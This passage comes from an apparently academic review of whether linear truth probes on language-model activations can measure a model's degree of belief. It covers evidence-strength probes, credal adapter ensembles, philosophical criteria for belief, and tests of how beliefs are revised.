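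The wording controls weaken the result further. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims had an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe's for any of the 22 models. Adding the activations lowered the classifier's score by 5.6 points. This drop probably reflects overfitting, so it doesn't prove that the activations contain nothing beyond the wording, but no other test found clear evidence that they contain more. Once the study accounted for wording, the probe's rank correlation with the grade fell to 0.11 and wasn't statistically significant in any model. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on a third scored 52, close to chance.

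Tayebi Arasteh also reports that language models represent strength of evidence separately from truth. The direction for strength predicted truth with an AUROC of 84 in the full dataset, where the two labels are correlated. In a smaller set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade of evidence, it predicted truth no better than chance, and the directions for strength and truth were perpendicular.

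This is weaker evidence than it seems. The balanced set contained only claims graded "high" or "low", and the two grades came almost entirely from different sources. The probe separated the grades with an AUROC of 99.9, compared with about 72 in the main test, so it was probably detecting the source. A direction that detects the source would be unrelated to truth in a balanced set even if the model did not represent evidence.

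Steering along the direction for strength of evidence changed the models' stated certainty no more than steering along random directions did. The probe could still help flag weakly supported claims for review (median AUROC 69), but a classifier that reads the text does about as well.

### Representing evidence without using it to revise

The medical study and the coin experiments measure different things, so their results are compatible. The probe in the medical study predicts how well supported other people consider a claim to be, while the coin experiments measure how strongly a model's own answer resists new evidence. A model can represent that level of support without using it to control how much new evidence changes its answer.

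A language model can represent how much evidence it has but make little use of that information. When a prompt says that a coin was tossed 8 or 64 times, a model has to process that number along with the rest of the text, yet in the smallest models the number had little effect on how far the answer moved. Similarly, a model could represent that several large trials support a treatment, but give up its belief in the treatment as easily as if it were based on a single small trial.

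Nobody has tested with medical claims whether language models use what they represent about the strength of evidence. Researchers could choose two claims that a model considers equally likely, one with strong evidence and one with weak evidence, and add the same contrary finding to the prompt for each. If the model uses this information, its probability for the weakly supported claim should fall more.

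### Credal language models

Another approach is to represent uncertainty about a probability with several versions of a model instead of one. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply the idea of imprecise credences in this way:

1. They train several small add-ons, called adapters, for the same language model. The adapters learn from the same data, but with different settings and different random samples of it.
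2. For each possible answer, they record the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives it.
3. The system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns every answer that this rule doesn't exclude.

Suppose the adapters give answer A probabilities from 0.50 to 0.70 and answer B probabilities from 0.20 to 0.40. The system returns only A. If one adapter gave B a probability of 0.55, the system would return both. Averaging the adapters could hide this disagreement.

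On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91% of the time, and 89 to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the text that came with the questions, the system committed to an answer only 65 to 71% of the time, down from 87 to 92%. The system's ranges therefore respond to at least some changes in the quality of the evidence.

But the width of a range measures disagreement between adapters, not a lack of evidence. Adding another adapter can widen the range but never narrow it, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The adapters also share the same underlying model, so they may all reproduce an error it learned in training. The coin task would be a useful test because, if the range reflects the amount of evidence, it should be narrower after 64 tosses than after 8, as Walley's range is.

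## What can a single truth probe tell us about how strongly a model believes something?

A truth probe can distinguish familiar facts from familiar falsehoods, but its score is a poor measure of how strongly a model believes a statement it knows little about. Nearly all the statements in a typical training set are clearly true or clearly false, and many different probes fit them equally well. These probes can give very different scores to other kinds of statement, and the training data don't determine which of those scores, if any, is the model's credence.

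### What it takes to represent a belief

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods may not measure these credences even if they exist.

The literal reading sets a high standard for a truth probe. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually want more than a well-calibrated number, even if such a number is useful whatever it represents. Researchers hope to train models to be honest about their own confidence, and a model can be well calibrated just by imitating someone who is.

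They accept that truth probes are some evidence for credences in this literal sense, since a probe could not beat chance unless the activations contained information about truth. But that information may not be part of a belief. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, a probe could detect those instead. A model could also represent truth in a belief-like way without attaching a number to each proposition. Research on separate uncertainty signals bears mainly on this last possibility.

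Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. On their view, base models generally have no beliefs, because their internal states only need to help predict text, whether or not the text is true. Models fine-tuned for truthfulness might have beliefs. Researchers often train truth probes on base models, as in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). If Hofweber and colleagues are right, such a probe does not measure a credence of the base model, no matter how accurate the probe is.

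Herrmann and Levinstein take a more practical approach. One common way to measure a person's credence is to offer bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal representation of belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | Why it isn't enough alone |
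|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores are right about statements the model should know | On settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online |
| Coherence | The scores obey the laws of probability and don't depend on wording | Other properties are just as coherent, such as being true and easy to verify |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects | It makes a representation convenient for researchers, whatever it represents |
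| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief when it produces text | Nobody understands how models produce text well enough to test this in general |

They illustrate use with the example of a model asked what to take outside in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, the representation probably functioned as a belief.

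A method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 shows what can go wrong when researchers rely on coherence. It trains a probe without any labels. For a statement φ and its negation ¬φ, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, set out, it minimises the average of

[1 − p(φ) − p(¬φ)]² + min{p(φ), p(¬φ)}²

The first term is 0 when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term penalizes that solution. Two scores of 0.5 add 0.25 to the loss, while scores of 1 and 0 add nothing. Training therefore pushes every score towards an extreme, even for statements the model knows nothing about. Such a probe may still be useful for sorting statements, but its training discourages the middle scores it would need to represent credence.

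### An illustration in two dimensions

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an activation consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. True statements lie at (3, 0), false ones at (−3, 0), and statements the model knows nothing about at (1, 4). A probe gives each statement the score

σ(x + cy)

where *c* is the weight on *y*. Because *y* is 0 for every true and false statement, *c* has no effect on their scores, and a training set of true and false statements can't reveal what *c* should be. It makes a great difference to the unknown statements. The last column assumes that negating an unknown statement reverses *x* and leaves *y* alone, which puts the negation at (−1, 4).

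| c | True | False | Unknown | Negation of unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

With *c* at 0.5, the probe scores an unknown statement exactly as high as a well-known fact.

In practice, regularisation (a penalty on large weights) often determines *c*. In this illustration the penalty sets *c* to 0, because any other value adds to the weights without improving the fit. The score of 0.73 therefore reflects a preference for small weights rather than evidence about belief. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that such penalties amount to a prior distribution over the weights. Researchers usually set the penalty's strength by checking accuracy on held-out examples, as Miao and Ungar did for their confidence probes. If the held-out statements are all clearly true or clearly false, this check can't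 detect a bad value of *c* either.

Real training sets are also less balanced. Suppose *y* measures unfamiliarity and the true statements are slightly more familiar than the false ones, so that the true ones lie at (3, −1) and the false ones at (−3, 1). A mean-difference probe then points along (3, −1), which makes *c* equal to −1/3 if the weight on *x* stays at 1. The unknown statements now score 0.42 instead of 0.73, so a slight imbalance in the choice of facts has moved them from probably true to probably false. This could be why the two-way probes described earlier classified most statements about invented cities as false in one version of a Gemma model and true in another.

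A probe's scores also depend on the overall size of its weights. If true and false statements are perfectly separable and there is no penalty on large weights, logistic regression can always improve its fit by enlarging them. Doubling both weights in the illustration, with *c* at 0, raises the score of true statements from 0.95 to 0.998 and that of unknown ones from 0.73 to 0.88. The ranking stays the same, but the numbers depend on the penalty or on when training stops. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* similarly notes that squashing a probe's raw output into the range 0 to 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found this problem in probes that predict whether a model's forecast will prove right. Two designs distinguished right from wrong forecasts about equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other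 was much better calibrated.

Real probes can also separate the same classes while pointing in different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models rank instructions rather than truth, fitted directions in Llama-3.1-8B by three standard methods. All three separated the classes cleanly, yet the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions was only 0.02 to 0.30. Noise may explain part of the difference, but when directions differ this much, an activation unlike the training examples could get a high score from one probe and a low score from another.

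*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes with and without a penalty by intervening on the network. When the researchers used the intervention results to choose the penalty, the probes mostly followed directions that the network used. Unpenalised probes did not, because they amplify noise in directions where the activations vary little. Someone building a truth probe could choose *c* in the same way, but the interventions would have to include statements about which the model has no information.

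### Which standards are at risk

Every value of *c* passes an accuracy test that uses only settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that researchers could add claims no model could reasonably believe or disbelieve, such as the one about an even number of stars in the Milky Way. With these claims included, an accuracy test can penalise a bad probe. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between a probe's scores and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. If half of the added claims are true, a probe that always returns 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 on them, one that always returns 0.73 gets 0.30, and one that always returns 0.95 gets 0.45.

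If negation works as assumed, the probe's scores are coherent only when *c* is 0. In the table, the scores of an unknown statement and its negation then add up to 1, compared with 1.68 when *c* is 0.5 and 0.32 when it is −0.5. But coherence doesn't make the statement's score of 0.73 correct, and no value of *c* gives both the statement and its negation 0.5. To bring both scores close to 0.5, the weight on *x* would have to shrink as *y* increases. The formula σ(x/(1 + y)) does this, giving 0.55 and 0.45 while leaving the scores of true and false statements unchanged. A linear probe can't do this because its weight on *x* is the same everywhere.

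Dies and colleagues tested whether the three-class probe's scores were coherent by comparing its probabilities for two separate statements with those for a sentence of the form "Given x, P.", using a version of probability theory that allows for "neither". At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and subject, but the violations were usually small. The typical correction to each probability was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. The probe also gave different results for "x and P" and "P and x", which mean the same thing. The scores are close enough to coherent for some purposes, but a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.

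A separate structure for uncertainty would be less of a problem for uniformity, because one direction could still separate true from false statements in every subject while leaving the unknown ones undetermined. The failures of transfer described earlier are evidence against uniformity, but they would be even if models had no such structure.

Use is most at risk. If *y* influences what the model writes, a probe that ignores it captures only part of what functions as belief. Truth directions do have some of the effects expected of a belief. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in some water, followed by the hypothesis that the children are wet. They shifted the premise's activation along a truth direction and measured where the hypothesis fell on the same direction. Their results suggest that the direction helps the model make the inference,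 which is closer to the role of a belief than changing a TRUE or FALSE label. But *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that a model's predictions sometimes disagree with its truth direction. This could be because the model also relies on another signal, such as *y*, or because it is imitating text that it represents as false.

### The argument from depth

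Researchers tend to read truth and correctness from layers well before a model's last. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a direction that separates right from wrong answers worked best 60 to 70% of the way through each of the five models. The role-playing study read truth at layer 56 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe there cannot register what the entropy neurons of Stolfo and colleagues do in the last layer, because computation runs from earlier layers to later ones. If the model's degree of belief includes this final adjustment, the probe misses that part of it.

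How much this matters depends on how credence is defined. Hofweber and colleagues define it as the probability of assent divided by the combined probability of assent and dissent. Suppose a model is asked whether a proposition is true, and its logits are 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", which gives a credence of 0.88. An entropy neuron that shrinks the logits by 11% lowers the credence to 0.86, and one that halved them would lower it to 0.73. A middle-layer probe would give the same score in all three cases. So on this definition the last layer can change a credence without changing the truth score, although scaling the logits never moves a credence from one side of 0.5 to the other.

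Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence. The model would combine this tag with other information to produce text, so its output could change late in processing without the tag changing. Similarly, someone who is fairly sure of an answer may phrase it more cautiously in front of an expert without becoming less sure.

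A middle layer may also contain the information that later activates the entropy neurons, so a probe there could predict their effect even though it can't measure it directly. The argument from depth shows that a truth score can differ from the confidence of the final output, but it isn't strong evidence that the score misrepresents a belief.

### The case for the single probe

A defender of the single probe can argue that a credence is by definition one number, so a separate signal for the amount of evidence is useful additional information, not a second part of the credence. For example, someone who has watched two coin tosses and someone who has watched forty can both have a credence of 0.5 in heads. The second person has more evidence, but that doesn't make either credence wrong.

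Hofweber and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that a belief with a credence closer to 1 is harder to give up in light of new evidence. The example of the two coin watchers shows that credence alone doesn't determine how hard a belief is to give up, so the defence is stronger without this claim.

There is also some evidence that one number can summarise a model's belief well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tested how much predictive power remained using only a single stated probability. Over 90% remained for the best models, and considerably less for weak ones. This supports the idea of a single credence more than it supports truth probes, because the number came from the model's answer and not its activations. The study predicted other responses to the same case, so the result also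 doesn't show that the number predicts how a model would respond to new evidence.

Under the definition, a score can omit weight and still be a credence. But the definition doesn't resolve the difficulty in the two-dimensional illustration, which is that the same data support 0.73, 0.95 and 0.27.

The defender can reply to the argument from depth that mechanisms for predicting tokens, such as the next punctuation mark, need not bear on propositions. This reply largely succeeds, but it is weaker when the next token answers a question about the proposition, as in the "Yes" and "No" example, and when someone defines credence by that answer.

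For the illustration, the defender needs a way to settle *c*, and combining a statement with its negation offers one. Schouten and colleagues calculate

p = ½[1 + p(φ) − p(¬φ)]

In the illustration, this gives an unknown statement a score of 0.73 when *c* is 0 and 0.61 when *c* is 0.5 or −0.5. The range of possible scores shrinks from 0.27–0.95 to 0.61–0.73. If the researchers instead took half the difference between the log-odds of the two statements, the terms in *y* would cancel exactly and the score would be 0.73 for every *c*. This is a good answer to the objection that the score is arbitrary, as long as negation leaves *y* unchanged, although the overall size of the weights would still be arbitrary.

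But this method determines the score by discarding *y*. A probe that combines several signals could keep *y*, though researchers would then need to know how it should affect the score, and they can't learn that from a training set of true and false statements. They would have to add unknown statements and decide what score each deserves. If they chose 0.5, the probe would learn their view of what a model ought to believe, which may differ from what it does believe. Even if 0.5 were the right score, it would be the same whether the evidence was balanced or missing.

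Discarding *y* would be right if the separate structure served refusal instead of belief. A witness may think it 73% likely that a car was black and still decline to testify because the light was poor. Similarly, *y* might affect only whether a model answers. In that case, 0.73 would measure a real, if weak, inclination to believe the statement, and the objection from the two-dimensional illustration would fail.

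There is little evidence on whether the defender's view is correct. Steering with features for unknown names changed refusals, as the defender would expect, but it also made later layers attend less to the name, which suggests an effect on recall. There is even less evidence for whole statements, since the three-class experiments steered only with the direction for truth.

### Reading three classes

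Suppose a three-class probe returns probabilities of 0.3 for "true", 0.2 for "false" and 0.5 for "neither". There are at least three ways to turn these probabilities into a degree of belief. One is to use the probability of "true" by itself, which is 0.3. Another is to divide it by the combined probability of "true" and "false", which gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A third is to report a range from the probability of "true" to 1 minus the probability of "false", which gives 0.3 to 0.8.

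| Probabilities of true, false and neither | "True" alone | Renormalised credence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.60 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

The renormalised credence has the same form as Hofweber and colleagues' formula, with "neither" in place of the answers that neither assent nor dissent. Using it assumes that support for "neither" has no bearing on how likely the statement is, so it gives the same number in all three rows and leaves out the information that the third class was meant to provide. When "neither" has a probability of 1, the credence is undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0.

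The interval keeps this information. Its width equals the probability of "neither", and if negating a statement swaps the probabilities of "true" and "false", the interval for the negation in the middle row is correctly 0.2 to 0.7. But this assumes that the probability of "neither" measures how much evidence is missing. A classifier's probability may instead reflect how hard the statement is for it to classify. If a probe can't reliably separate real names from invented ones, it might return 0.5 for "neither" even when the model has plenty of information about the name. The wide interval would then wrongly suggest that the model lacks this information.

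Dies and colleagues use the probability of "true" alone in their main measure of stability, because they want a shift from "true" to "neither" to count as a loss of belief. Their second method renormalises the probabilities. It is reasonable to choose a method to suit the purpose, but the credence then depends on that choice as well as on the probe. They describe the probe's outputs as estimates of the model's support for a statement, and say that calibration doesn't make them a uniquely defined credence.

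### Pairing truth with knowledge

A second approach keeps the truth score and adds a separate score for how much the model knows, which could help distinguish balanced evidence from missing evidence. Unlike the three class probabilities, these two scores don't have to sum to 1, so a statement can have a truth score of 0.9 and a knowledge score of 0.1. A user might treat that statement differently from one with a truth score of 0.9 and a high knowledge score, or one with a truth score of 0.5 and a low knowledge score.

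This assumes that the knowledge score measures knowledge of the proposition and not just familiarity with a name in it. Training a probe to produce such a score requires labels for what the model knows, which are hard to obtain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher can check on a map that this is false, but the map doesn't show whether the model ever learned where Bissau is. Using invented names avoids this problem, but the probe may learn to detect odd names instead. Labels could also be based on agreement between repeated answers, but agreement can be high even when the model is wrong.

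The two scores together still can't distinguish some cases. For example, statements about a fair coin toss and a well-documented controversy could both have a truth score of 0.5 and a high knowledge score. The knowledge score also doesn't correct the truth score, whose value for unfamiliar statements may still depend on an arbitrary *c*. It mainly helps the user see when to distrust that value.

### Testing how a belief changes

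A third approach is to give the model new evidence and measure how far its answer or truth score moves. Li and colleagues hold that two internal states are the same belief only if every readout gives the same result for both, now and after the same new evidence. By this criterion, a score read from one activation fully describes a belief only if it also predicts how the belief will change.

The test assumes that researchers know how much the new evidence should count. This is easy for coin tosses, but there is no agreed way to decide how many observations a newspaper report contradicting a historical claim is worth. The test also assumes that the wording of the question doesn't affect the result, which was often false in the coin experiments. Finally, it requires the model to accept the new evidence. If the model's score stays the same after a contrary report, it may hold the original belief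 firmly, or it may not believe the report.

Schouten and colleagues show how to examine these assumptions with truth probes. In four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, they scored a hypothesis alone and after each of four additions: a relevant premise, the same premise marked as incorrect, an unrelated premise and random characters. If a model treats whatever the prompt asserts as true, marking the premise as incorrect should remove or reverse its effect. If the model relies on its own judgment of the premise, the label should make no difference. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but their scores often changed after unrelated ones too. A test of belief revision therefore needs irrelevant text as a control. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a score that changes with any added sentence for a belief based on little evidence.

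Some philosophers would object to making revision part of the definition of belief. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the norm of Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for them. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the question open but think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. On either view, a model could have a definite credence now and still revise it badly, so failing the test wouldn't show that the model never had the credence.
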